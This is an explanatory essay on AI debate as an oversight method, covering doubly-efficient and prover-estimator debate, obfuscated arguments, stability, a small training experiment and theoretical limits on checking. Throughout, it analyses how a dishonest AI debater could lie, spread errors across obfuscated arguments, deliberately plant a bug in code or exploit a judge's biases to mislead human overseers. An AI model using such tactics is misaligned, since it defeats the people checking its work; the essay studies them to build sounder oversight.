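Doubly-efficient debate covers questions whose answers a person could check by reading a complete argument, given enough time and care. The argument may be far longer than anyone would want to read, but the debaters must be able to produce all of it. They must also predict human answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate AI systems, and ask whether approximate predictions would be enough. Their theory also treats human judgement as correct. In slides for a talk on the work, they listed both obfuscated arguments and questions that people systematically get wrong as future work.

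*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a debate about a large code change to show how much the doubly-efficient protocol requires debaters to write down. In a recursive debate, Bob might question one function, then one call inside it, then which version of a library is installed, and Alice explains only the parts he questions. In the doubly-efficient version, she has to document how and why every piece of the code works, so that the text already answers any plausible criticism. The paper calls this a significant sacrifice, because recursion was meant to spare the debaters that work.

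If each claim in an argument splits into q subclaims and the tree of claims has d levels, exploring the whole tree takes about qᵈ steps, as Li and colleagues note. Alice must write out about a million leaf claims with ten subclaims at each split and six levels, and about 9.5 billion with 99 subclaims and five levels. The judge still checks one step, but the debaters have to produce and examine the rest. The protocol counts as efficient because the number of steps it takes is close to the length of the full argument, but that doesn't help if the full argument is too long to write.

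Another criticism, from Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) in *How to Avoid Debate*, is that debate assumes two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. The objection about equal capability applies less to doubly-efficient debate, where the dishonest side may be much stronger, although the honest side must still be able to run the whole procedure. The objection about truthfulness is harder to answer, because the theorem shows that honesty is a winning strategy but not that training will produce a debater that uses it.

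Chen and colleagues designed protocols in which a single AI convinces the judge. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible for some procedures that consult an oracle. If one wrong oracle answer can change the result and no opponent is there to point it out, the judge has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust procedures, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. If that fraction is 1%, their protocol with the fewest questions needs on the order of 100, multiplied by a factor for the certainty required. With fixed human answers, doubly-efficient debate doesn't need this robustness, because Bob can find the one wrong answer. But the single AI must still carry out the entire computation, so removing Bob does not shorten the argument.

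### Trying to bring recursion back

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) discusses arguments that are too long to write out. It argues that all AI reasoning should be divisible into human-sized steps, because human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and most theorists believe that any ordinary computer can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can still be enormous. If the number of steps in the human version of an argument were the hundredth power of the number in the AI's version, ten AI steps would become 10¹⁰⁰ human ones. This could happen if a model had learned a quick shortcut from its training data and the only human justification were about as long as the data.

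The post adds a second oracle to the theory to represent the AI debaters' knowledge. This oracle can answer some questions that people cannot, and it can also return "don't know". Each of its answers has a longer explanation in human steps. If every argument has t steps and there are k levels of explanation, a recursive debate should take about k × t steps instead of tᵏ.

Alice can undo this saving with an obfuscated argument made of answers that the AI oracle doesn't know. The three-move protocol avoids this because the debaters can predict the answers to all its questions.

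One proposed remedy is for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring example, he multiplies two large primes of his own and shows the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims to know the factors, Bob may continue the debate on his own question, where he can expose a lie because he knows the answer. If it says it doesn't know, he must choose a step from Alice's argument as before. The post calls such questions trapdoor instances. Bob must be able to create them together with their answers, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the questions that really come up. If she could, she would be able to escape the test by admitting ignorance only on his questions.

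Bob can't always plant a solved example. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If the question is to find an input that produces one fixed output, Bob would have to solve the puzzle himself before he could plant it. But if the output may vary, he can choose an input, compute its output, and ask Alice to find an input that produces it.

The post also discusses limiting debates to subjects where each question comes up about as often as its opposite. Bob could then pick a possible solution at random and ask whichever version of the question it solves. This fails because a question can be easy while its opposite is hard. For example, it is easy to find out whether a network has a route of at most a certain length between two points, but finding out whether it has a longer route that never visits a point twice is a classic hard problem, which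 debaters should not have to solve.

A reader asked why the fresh copy couldn't just say that it didn't know the factors of Bob's number. The reply was that Bob would indeed need some way to show that his question and Alice's were equally difficult, and that nobody had found a useful way to define this. Another reader suggested that obfuscation might be possible only in special circumstances, since a liar has to spread the possible error over many claims without contradicting herself. The reply was that weak forms are probably common, particularly in tasks such as finding the best example of something, where Alice may know that more searching would turn up a better answer. In most such cases, Bob could win with more computing time, and the judge could see whether the answer depended on which side had more. Factoring is harder because partial progress reveals almost nothing until someone finds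 a factor.

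## Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate blocks obfuscated arguments, but only by making Alice write out her whole argument. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced a protocol that restores recursion, so Alice again explains only the parts in dispute. In the older games, Bob has to pick the subclaim to attack and loses if he picks badly. The main change is that he now only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. If neither debater can find the flaw in her argument, she can't show this.

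### Round by round

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. At the start, Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
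4. The judge works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that subclaim alone.

In the last round, the claim is simple enough for the judge to decide, and the judge's verdict replaces Bob's new figures in the comparison.

The stake in round k is rᵏ, where r is a fixed number greater than 2. Alice gains in proportion to rᵏ if Bob's earlier figure turns out to be wrong in the direction she named, and loses in the same proportion if it is wrong in the other direction. If she said "about right", she neither gains nor loses. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and gains whatever she loses.

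Suppose r is 3 and Alice truthfully claims that a code change is safe to merge. Bob wants to deny the claim and gives it a probability of 0.6. Alice says in every round that this probability is too low.

| Round | Bob's earlier figure | Figure it is compared with | Alice's result at full stake | Scaled by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5, from Bob's subclaims | −3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6, from Bob's subclaims | −9 | −0.9 |
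| 3 | 0.7 | 1, from the judge | +27 | +8.1 |

Bob wins the first two rounds by giving even lower figures than before, but the judge then finds the last claim true. At full stakes Alice finishes 15 points ahead, because she loses 3 and 9 but gains 27. She comes out ahead however long Bob delays the loss, since with r = 3 all the earlier stakes together are less than half of the next one. Bob can't avoid the loss by turning honest halfway through either, because his honest figures would clash with his earlier lie and Alice would collect her gain in that round. She could then say "about right" for the rest of the debate.

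Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a yes or no drawn at random using Bob's opening probability. When both debaters are honest, she always gets this reward and nothing else. A dishonest Alice facing an honest Bob doesn't get it, so lying benefits her only if she can make up for the lost reward in the later rounds.

### Why Bob need not find the flaw

In the logic example from 2020, Alice supported a false claim F with "A" and "A implies F", and Bob had to guess which of the two was false. Now he can give "A" a probability of 0.5 and say that "A implies F" is false if A is true, and true if A is false. These estimates give F a probability of zero, which matches his opening estimate. Alice can challenge the 0.5 for "A" as too low or too high, but she can only guess which. If the judge could settle A, she would be as likely to win half the stake as to lose half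 of it.

Factoring works similarly. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number has no prime factor, and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob knows that exactly one range contains the smaller factor, but all ten seem equally likely, so he gives each claim of the form "there is no factor in this range" a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks a range and says 0.9 is too low, she has a nine in ten chance of being right and gaining a tenth of the stake, and a one in ten chance of being wrong and losing nine tenths of it. Her average gain is zero, and it is also zero if she says "too high".

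Bob's probabilities therefore only need to be ones that Alice can't improve on, even if they are far from the truth on particular subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this precise using indistinguishability, a concept from cryptography and statistics. They compare the true answers to the subclaims with answers drawn at random from Bob's probabilities. A test is any quick calculation that uses Alice's own strategy to score a set of answers. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if no test gives the two sets noticeably different average scores.

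Alice's reward is a test of this kind, so if no such test can distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth, she can't get much reward by predicting his errors.

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare an obfuscated argument to a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs without being able to find one, and its writer may not know where they are. Under this protocol, the reviewer can give low marks to the claims that each part works, and the writer has to say which mark is too low. A careful programmer can answer low marks with tests. Even if no single test is convincing, enough tests together make it likely that the code works.

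### How the proof constructs Bob's strategy

It isn't obvious that Bob can produce such figures without far more computing power than Alice, since some of her subclaims may be infeasible to check. The proof shows that a fairly small strategy always exists, and constructs it by online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a set of numbers through many small corrections. With Alice's strategy held fixed, it goes like this:

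1. Start by giving every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability.
2. Look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, whose average score on Bob's figures differs from its score on the true answers by more than a small amount δ.
3. Shift Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the difference.
4. Repeat until no test finds a difference larger than δ.

A known theorem about gradient descent limits how many corrections this can take, even if each test is chosen to be as hard as possible. The limit grows with 1/δ², so halving the permitted difference roughly quadruples it. Bob's finished strategy is a record of all the corrections. To give probabilities for a new set of subclaims, he runs through the record and uses Alice's strategy wherever a correction used it.

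Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can carry out this procedure, because the second step compares Bob's figures with the true answers, which could take exponential time to find. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but not whether training would find him.

Bob's "limited size" can also be very large. He has to represent a probability for every combination of answers, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations. The bound on his size contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The theory treats q as a constant, so this factor doesn't grow with the length of the question, and a real model might need much less than the bound allows. But "comparable computing power" describes how the required computation grows, and doesn't mean that an ordinary copy of Alice would be enough.

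### Averages, and who commits first

In the factoring example, Alice lied and still came out ahead in nine debates out of ten, but her one large loss cancelled the small gains. A single debate can therefore reward the wrong side. The guarantee applies to Alice's average reward over many questions of the kind used in training. This is enough for training, which adjusts a model according to its rewards over many examples, but it is much less useful to someone who wants a verdict on one important question.

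The proof also relies on the order in which the debaters choose their strategies. Bob's estimates are built from Alice's strategy, so she has to commit to hers before he can reply. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other gives the best reply. For every dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, some Bob, possibly a different one for each strategy, can hold her average reward below what honesty would earn her. The guarantee for an honest Alice with a suitable argument is stronger, because she earns her reward against any Bob, however much computing power he has.

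At such an equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly if she can find suitable arguments for nearly all of them. If every tolerance in the July 2026 proof is set to 1%, she is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times during training for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her. They also suggest taking Bob's probabilities directly from those a language model assigns to possible next words, such as "true" and "false". Li and colleagues later designed a protocol that avoids both weaknesses, because honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the opponent does.

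### Small errors that add up

An honest Alice can still lose if small errors in the probabilities of her subclaims produce a large error in the probability of her main claim. Suppose her claim is true and rests on ten subclaims that must all hold. Bob rates each of them at 0.93. If he treats them as independent, the probability that all ten hold is 0.93¹⁰, or about 0.48. Alice can't point to any subclaim on which he is wrong by more than 0.07. When the debate moves to one of them, he can spread that small error over another ten subclaims.

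A majority vote doesn't have this weakness. If Alice's claim needs only six of the ten subclaims to be true, Bob's figures of 0.93 imply that it is almost certainly true. To deny it, he would have to be badly wrong about several subclaims, and she could pick one of those.

Bob can do more damage if he links his errors. In the first case, he can say that at most one of the ten subclaims will fail, with a 7% chance for each. In the second case, he can say there is a 7% chance that the first five fail together and another 7% chance that the last five do.

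| Bob rates all ten true subclaims at 0.93 | All ten must hold | Six of ten are enough |
|---|---|---|
| His errors are independent | 0.48 | 0.9997 |
| His errors are linked to do the most damage | 0.30 | 0.86 |

A property called stability protects the vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it with a number ρ. If Bob is wrong by at most ε about each subclaim, he can shift the probability of the main claim by at most ρ times ε. For ten subclaims that must all hold, ρ is 10, so errors of 0.07 can lower the probability of Alice's main claim by up to 0.70. When all ten are true but only six need to be, ρ is 2, so the same errors can lower it by at most 0.14.

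Linked errors also led to a correction to the paper. The 2025 definition limited how wrong Bob could be about each subclaim given his answers to the earlier ones. When five subclaims fail together, the fifth is certain to fail once the first four have. Bob's error is then as large as possible, although his overall probability for the fifth subclaim is off by only 0.07. The old definition therefore excluded the errors that hurt a majority vote most. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that this made the main theorem wrong, and they repaired the theorem by defining stability through each subclaim's overall probability. They became coauthors in the version dated 23 July 2026.

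In the corrected protocol, the stake grows by a factor of ρ in each round, which is just enough to offset the way Bob can dilute a lie. Take a true claim with two levels of splits and ρ = 2, so that the stakes are 1 at the start and then 2, 4 and 8:

1. Bob opens with 0.2 and is wrong by 0.8. Alice's expected opening reward falls from 1 to 0.2.
2. To keep his figures consistent, he must be wrong by at least 0.4 on some subclaim. Alice picks that one.
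3. At the next split, he must be wrong by at least 0.2 on some leaf claim. She picks that one too.
4. The judge finds the leaf claim true, and Alice gains 0.2 times 8, which is 1.6.

She ends with 1.8, but she would have ended with 1 if Bob had been honest. More levels don't help him, because each one halves his smallest possible error but doubles the stake.

If the argument is less stable, the stakes have to rise faster, so honesty earns a smaller share of the total. With d levels of splits, an honest Alice earns 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the final stake. A debate with three levels of ten-way splits has 1,000 leaves. If six of the ten subclaims are enough at each split (ρ = 2), she earns 1/16 of the final stake. If all ten must hold (ρ = 10), she earns 1/10,000, which would be hard to detect in training among the random gains and losses of individual debates, and checking one leaf at random would work as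 well as the debate.

### Why instability costs only the honest side

Stability matters only when Alice is telling the truth and Bob is trying to deny it. When her claim is false, Bob can defend against it without stability by giving figures that she can't improve on. This works whether she uses a vote, a chain of steps or an obfuscated argument. Completeness therefore depends on stability but soundness doesn't, which is why Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as a condition for usefulness and not for safety.

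The protocol cannot distinguish honest unstable arguments from obfuscated ones, so it treats them alike. A true claim loses if Alice can support it only with an unstable argument. But she needs only one stable argument, even if many unstable ones exist, and training should push her towards it because unstable arguments aren't rewarded.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a reasonable demand when an argument depends on human opinion. Researchers who pool many studies often drop each one in turn to check whether the conclusion still holds, and a conclusion that depends on a single study is suspect. The demand seems less reasonable for a mathematical proof or a computer program, which may depend on every step and still be sound.

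Alice also has to know the answers to her own subclaims, a condition the paper calls provability. In a comment on the post, Irving explained why stability alone is not enough. A known algebraic trick can rewrite almost any problem so that many separate pieces of evidence support each answer. The rewritten argument would be stable, but Alice would not know whether its subclaims were true.

One way to get a stable argument is to collect independent evidence. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that this works if every human judgement in the argument has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it. They adapted a method that John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines out of unreliable parts, in which several components do the same job and the majority decides. If three sources are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time when they err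 independently, but only 90% of the time when all three copied the same report.

Asking the judge more questions can't establish that the sources are independent, because someone has to know where the evidence came from. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post whose writer says specialists haven't checked it, argues that this undermines the majority-vote method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already acknowledged the difficulty. It affects safety as well as usefulness, because the vote replaces the original question with one about what most of the evidence supports. If the sources share an error, Alice can answer the new question correctly and still be wrong about the original.

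How often real questions have stable arguments is a separate matter, and Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that their work does not settle it.

### Bob has to know what Alice knows

A reader of the post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the factoring example, she could pick any of the nine ranges without a factor and say that Bob's 0.9 is too low. She would gain a tenth of the stake each time and avoid the large loss.

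Irving replied that the theory excludes this case. Alice and Bob share a set of heuristics, which the paper represents as functions that either can call. In practice, they would be the same model or very similar ones. He added that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning, or at least the material she worked from, and that the guarantee fails if she is a stronger or very different model. He summed up the requirement as "B knows what A knows" and conceded that the paper had not spelled it out because he and his colleagues had taken it for granted for years.

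The assumption is demanding because a copy of Alice has her general knowledge but doesn't know what she did in this particular case. If she deliberately put a bug in line 400 of a program, a copy that sees only the program may have no better idea than anyone else where to look. Access to her reasoning would help if she had written the plan down. Training makes the assumption harder to meet, because two copies that learn different roles will gradually become different models. Prover-estimator debate therefore gives up doubly-efficient debate's protection against a much stronger opponent in return for shorter arguments.

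The proofs also assume that the judge's verdicts at the leaves are correct. Charlie Steiner, another reader, pointed out that Alice writes and chooses the subclaims, so she could exploit any consistent human bias.

### The dispute over the 2020 examples

In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten recursive methods. She had no complaint about the post, which discusses the limits openly, but she called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading" and expected it to change in the next version. The July 2026 version has the same title, though its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem under certain stability assumptions.

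Jacob Pfau, a co-author of AISI's safety case sketch, asked her to explain and suggested two possible reasons. She might have already known that obfuscated arguments could be a problem only for completeness, in which case the result should still be new to most other people. Or she might doubt that the small Bob in the proof is small enough to matter in practice.

Barnes answered that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano. She had always seen them as a problem of completeness. Soundness alone was never hard to get, because a judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated won't be fooled. But honest experts also give long arguments that could fail at any step, and the judge needs some way to accept those without accepting the false ones.

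The honest trees from 2020 were of this kind, which supports her reading. Under the new protocol, a dishonest Bob can still defeat such an argument by doubting each step slightly, so the honest debater must find a more stable argument or lose.

Pfau's first point still partly holds. Ignoring suspicious arguments requires a judge who can recognise them, and in 2020 nobody had found a reliable way to do so. Prover-estimator debate doesn't require this, because a dishonest Alice gains nothing on average whether or not her argument looks suspicious. It also gives an honest Alice a goal, which is to make her argument stable. Barnes thought her honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments by drawing on independent lines of evidence. Nobody has since tested this on the physics puzzles.

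She also described a fuller solution, a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would be able to find a flaw in an argument if it had one, and could accept a long and delicate argument when they would. In the proof that RSA-2048 isn't prime, the debaters can use mathematical concepts to check quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so they would know which part to look at if the proof contained a flaw. They have no such concepts for deciding which range contains a factor. The outcome of prover-estimator debate depends only on how errors in the subclaims affect the conclusion, so the protocol rejects the delicate argument in either case.

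Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. He said that AISI hoped to see more experiments with human participants and to build datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, because most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. The two sides therefore agree about what the theorem proves, but differ over whether protection against false arguments counts as avoiding obfuscation when many sound arguments are lost too.

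### An attempt to train it

The theorem shows that honesty earns the highest reward at equilibrium, but someone still has to train two models to reach that equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe their experiment as the first to implement the whole protocol with language models. They used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. Alice and Bob began as identical copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is tiny by current standards. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and decided each leaf claim by majority vote over several checks.

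Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each question. Guan and Hou updated Bob every time and Alice every fifth time, as he is meant to adapt to her. They trained Alice by reinforcement learning on her rewards. Bob learned from the judge models' labels for the subclaims, with a penalty equal to his squared error. His training was simpler than in the theory, where he learns only from the points that he and Alice win from each other.

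Neither model learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and his penalty went up and down without a clear trend, although it did not reach some of the worst values seen when Guan and Hou ran debates without training. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and by one measure her behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

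A transcript from the three-billion version suggests why. Alice's first subclaim didn't represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the next one had little to do with the first. Bob's estimates stayed close to 0.5 even though he could see the passage. Neither debater could then learn much from the judge models' verdicts on such muddled claims.

Guan and Hou conclude that models trained by gradient descent don't necessarily learn honesty from rewards that favour it at equilibrium. They call the failure structural rather than a result of small scale. This goes further than their evidence, because they also list small models, limited computing power and short debates among the likely causes. Because Alice barely changed, the experiment can't show what a model that did learn would learn from the protocol. It is better evidence that the protocol requires, from the start, a prover that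 can split a claim sensibly and an estimator that gives meaningful probabilities.

It also didn't test obfuscation. The debates were too shallow to make a flaw hard to find, and Guan and Hou had no set of arguments with known hidden errors. They recommend training Bob separately, on claims that a program can check, until his probabilities are reliable. They also recommend trying obfuscated arguments only once both debaters can learn from ordinary ones.

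## Which arguments any protocol of this kind can check

Prover-estimator debate depends on Bob giving good probabilities, which Guan and Hou's small models never learned to do. Li and colleagues designed a protocol that accepts the same stable arguments without asking Bob for probabilities. They also proved that, under the usual assumptions about human judgement, no other protocol can check unstable arguments much more efficiently.

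### Bob samples instead of estimating

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a simple rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim holds if most of its subclaims hold". They also fix a limit on how sensitive a split may be. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers every one of them "true" or "false". Under the agreed rule, these answers must give the same result that she is already defending, or she loses at once.
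2. Bob works out how easily errors in her answers could reverse that result. If the split is more sensitive than the limit allows, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with odds that he calculates from the rule and her answers. The next round is about that subclaim alone.

At the last level, the judge decides one leaf claim, and Alice wins if her answer was right.

Li and colleagues return to their example of an AI agent carrying out a social science project. The agent claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and the judge would accept this if most published papers on the subject were sound and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If it is false that most papers qualify, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are wrong. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding a wrong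 answer, even if he doesn't know which ones are wrong.

If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers qualify, one wrong answer among those 50 would reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can show that the split is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

### Fractional block sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, Li and colleagues use a number called fractional block sensitivity, from the branch of complexity theory that studies how much of its input an algorithm has to read. Call a set of subclaims sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in that set would reverse the result. Each sensitive set B gets a weight w(B), and the fractional block sensitivity ρ is the largest total weight that the following linear program allows:

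```
maximise    the sum of w(B) over all sensitive sets B
subject to  w(B) ≥ 0 for every B
            for each subclaim i, the weights of the sets
            that contain i add up to at most 1
```

ρ is the number of separate ways to overturn the result, with ways that share subclaims counted only in part. If any one of 50 papers could overturn it, ρ is 50. If it takes 17 papers out of 66, ρ is 66/17, or nearly four.

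| Alice's answers | Errors that reverse the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | any 17 of the 66 | about 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | any 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| All n parts hold, and all must hold | any 1 of the n | n |
| One of n parts fails, and all must hold | that one part | 1 |

The last two rows have the same rule but differ in what Alice claims. If she claims that every part of a design works, all n of her answers must be correct, but if she claims that the design fails, she only has to name the faulty part, so Bob knows which part to check.

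Every linear program has a counterpart, called its dual, with the same optimum. Here the dual gives each subclaim i a weight t(i) and minimizes the total weight, while requiring the weights in each sensitive set to add up to at least 1. The minimum is again ρ. Bob picks subclaim i with probability t(i)/ρ.

These odds need not be equal. Suppose the claim now holds only if one landmark study is sound and most of the 99 papers support the claim. The landmark study alone is a sensitive set and gets a weight of 1, while each of the 66 supporting papers gets 1/17. The weights total about 4.9, so Bob picks the landmark study about 20% of the time and each supporting paper about 1.2% of the time. If he chose evenly among all 100 studies, he would pick the landmark study only 1% of the time.

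Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the July 2026 version of their paper that this number also measures the stability that prover-estimator debate requires. If six true subclaims out of ten are enough, reversing the result takes five errors, so ρ is 10/5 = 2, as before.

### The chance of catching a lie

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. Correcting all her wrong answers about the subclaims would make the rule give the true result, which is the opposite of hers. Her wrong answers are therefore a sensitive set, and Bob's weights on them add up to at least 1. All his weights add up to ρ, so he picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

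Alice then has to defend another false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. If the tree has d levels of splits and no split has a sensitivity above ρ, the debate reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

With three levels and a ρ of at most 4, Bob catches a lie in at least one debate out of 4³, or 64. A lying Alice could still win up to 63 times out of 64, so the developer has to repeat the debate and accept her answer only if she wins every time. After 191 debates, the chance of catching a lie is at least 95%, and the judge has had to decide one leaf claim per debate. A complete check of a tree with 99 subclaims at each split would cover 99³, or 970,299, leaves.

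Requiring Alice to win every time is safe only if the judge is never wrong. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaf claims, an honest Alice has only about a 15% chance of winning all 191 debates. The developer would then need to run more debates and compare her loss rate with the judge's error rate.

Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that, when neither debater can find a flaw, a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably reveal any that exist. The new protocol is a weighted form of random checking, and ρᵈ indicates how much checking an argument needs. In the example with 99 papers at each of three levels, checking with even odds would reach a false leaf about once in 200 debates, and checking with Bob's odds would reach one about once in 58. The weighting helps much more when a few subclaims matter far more than the rest.

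In the obfuscated logic example from 2020, each claim rests on two statements that must both be true, so ρ is 2. After ten levels, ρᵈ is 1,024, which equals the number of leaves. Under the protocol, Bob still can't find the single false leaf faster than by searching for it. In the factoring example, Alice splits her claim into ten ranges, so ρ is 10 and a limit of 4 would rule out the argument immediately.

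### What changes from the 2025 protocol

Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that lying gives no advantage on average, and only if Bob adapts to a strategy that Alice has already chosen. The new guarantees hold for each question. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate, whatever Bob does. If her answer is false, Bob's sampling has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing it, regardless of her strategy. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. They expect this to make training more stable than with the 2025 protocol, but report no training experiments.

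The new proof also drops the assumption that Bob knows what Alice knows. If Alice has hidden a bug in line 400 of a program, knowing where it is doesn't help her, because the debate's next step is chosen at random.

Bob's part requires only the agreed rule, Alice's answers and a source of random numbers, so he doesn't have to learn anything either, and ordinary software could play his part. This software is easy to write for votes and for claims whose parts must all hold, because the right weights are obvious. But a more complicated rule with 99 subclaims could have close to 2⁹⁹ sensitive sets, far too many to list.

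If software can play Bob, the protocol no longer needs a second AI system and is close to the single-AI protocols of Chen and colleagues. Both use spot checks, but they differ in two main ways. Chen and colleagues count every human answer equally, so the landmark study example would fail their robustness condition, because one wrong answer can reverse its result. Their AI must also carry out a complete procedure written in advance, while Alice can invent her splits during the debate and has to explain only the branch Bob picks.

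Alice's task is as hard as before, because she must still find a split that is stable at every level and know the right answer to every subclaim in it, including those Bob never picks. The protocol therefore covers the same arguments as prover-estimator debate, with stronger guarantees.

### A limit on all such protocols

Li and colleagues next asked whether a better protocol would need fewer checks. To make checking as easy as possible, they let the judge work with an honest Bob and let both see Alice's entire tree. Together, the two may ask the oracle m questions, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. They assumed that each leaf has a different question and that every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ.

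They proved that for any such checker there is another possible set of human answers that makes the top claim false if it was true, or true if it was false, but changes the checker's chance of accepting the claim by at most m/ρᵈ. The proof constructs these answers in four steps:

1. Start with the actual human answers, and work out how likely the checker is to ask about each leaf. These probabilities add up to at most m.
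2. At the top split, find a sensitive set of subclaims whose branches receive at most 1/ρ of the checker's questions. The definition of ρ guarantees that one exists.
3. Inside each of those subclaims, find a sensitive set that receives at most 1/ρ of the questions asked there. Continue in the same way down to the leaves.
4. Reverse the human answers at the leaves found. The top claim changes, but the checker notices only if it asks about one of these leaves, which happens with probability at most m/ρᵈ.

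A checker that is right at least 90% of the time therefore needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 52 questions. If every claim splits into ten parts that must all hold, a tree with six levels has a million leaves and the checker needs at least 800,000 questions, which saves little over checking every leaf.

This limit applies to Bob and the judge together, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which needs only one human answer for the same tree. In that protocol, Bob predicts the answer at every leaf, about a million predictions in this example, and then shows the judge the one that Alice got wrong. The theorem means that Bob and the judge have to work through ρᵈ questions between them, and a protocol can only decide how to share that work between people and machines.

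The limit also applies to a particular tree, so checking takes less work if Alice can find a more stable argument for the same answer. And the limit assumes that the checker can learn about a leaf only by asking about it. A real Bob might have good reasons to suspect one branch more than another, but neither the theorem nor the sampling protocol accounts for such knowledge.

### What might get around it

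The theorem treats human judgement as a black box. In complexity theory, a result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same black box. Chen and colleagues cite the AISI alignment team's view that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The most powerful classical results do not relativise, and the reason shows what it would take to get around the theorem's limit.

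A classical theorem shows that a single untrusted machine can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The method turns logic into algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other numbers, such as 5 or 12. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so a mistake in one entry of the original calculation changes the polynomial's value almost everywhere. If the checker picks one of a million points at random, it has at most a one in a thousand chance of missing a false polynomial.

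This method doesn't work with people, though it would otherwise be an ideal remedy for unstable arguments. A person can say whether a particular study has a clear flaw, but the method would also need an answer to a "question" whose coded form contains a 5 where every real question has a 0 or a 1, and no such question exists. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt the method to human judgement, because that would essentially require reading the code that produces human judgement. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about human judgement might help.

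Chen and colleagues studied one such assumption, that a low-degree polynomial can represent the oracle. In their protocol, the AI commits to two polynomials, one encoding all the questions it asked the oracle during its computation and the other encoding all the answers. It also proves that the computation reaches the claimed result with those questions and answers. The checker then picks a random point, has the AI reveal the value of both polynomials there, and asks the oracle one question to check that the two values match. A single wrong answer would cause a mismatch at almost every point, so one question is enough however unstable the computation is.

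This works only if the oracle can answer at those extra points. A standard calculation can extend a fixed database to them, and Chen and colleagues suggest the web as an example of such a database. They present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, but they don't show that human judgement is one of these. The guarantee also depends on a cryptographic assumption, so it holds only against an AI with limited computing power.

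A developer might replace the person with a model trained to predict human ratings, since every calculation in such a model can be inspected. The algebraic methods could then verify what the model predicts, however delicate the argument, but not whether the person would agree. Any error in the model would therefore carry over into the verdict.

A protocol could also use what Bob knows. Li and colleagues suggest that he might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since he can solve the same problems as she can. This resembles the protocol Barnes hoped for, which would accept a long and delicate argument if the debaters would be able to find any flaw in it. The trapdoor questions proposed in 2024 were one such attempt, but it was difficult to show that Bob's question was as hard as Alice's. The new theorem does not rule out a better attempt, because its model does not include Bob's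 knowledge.

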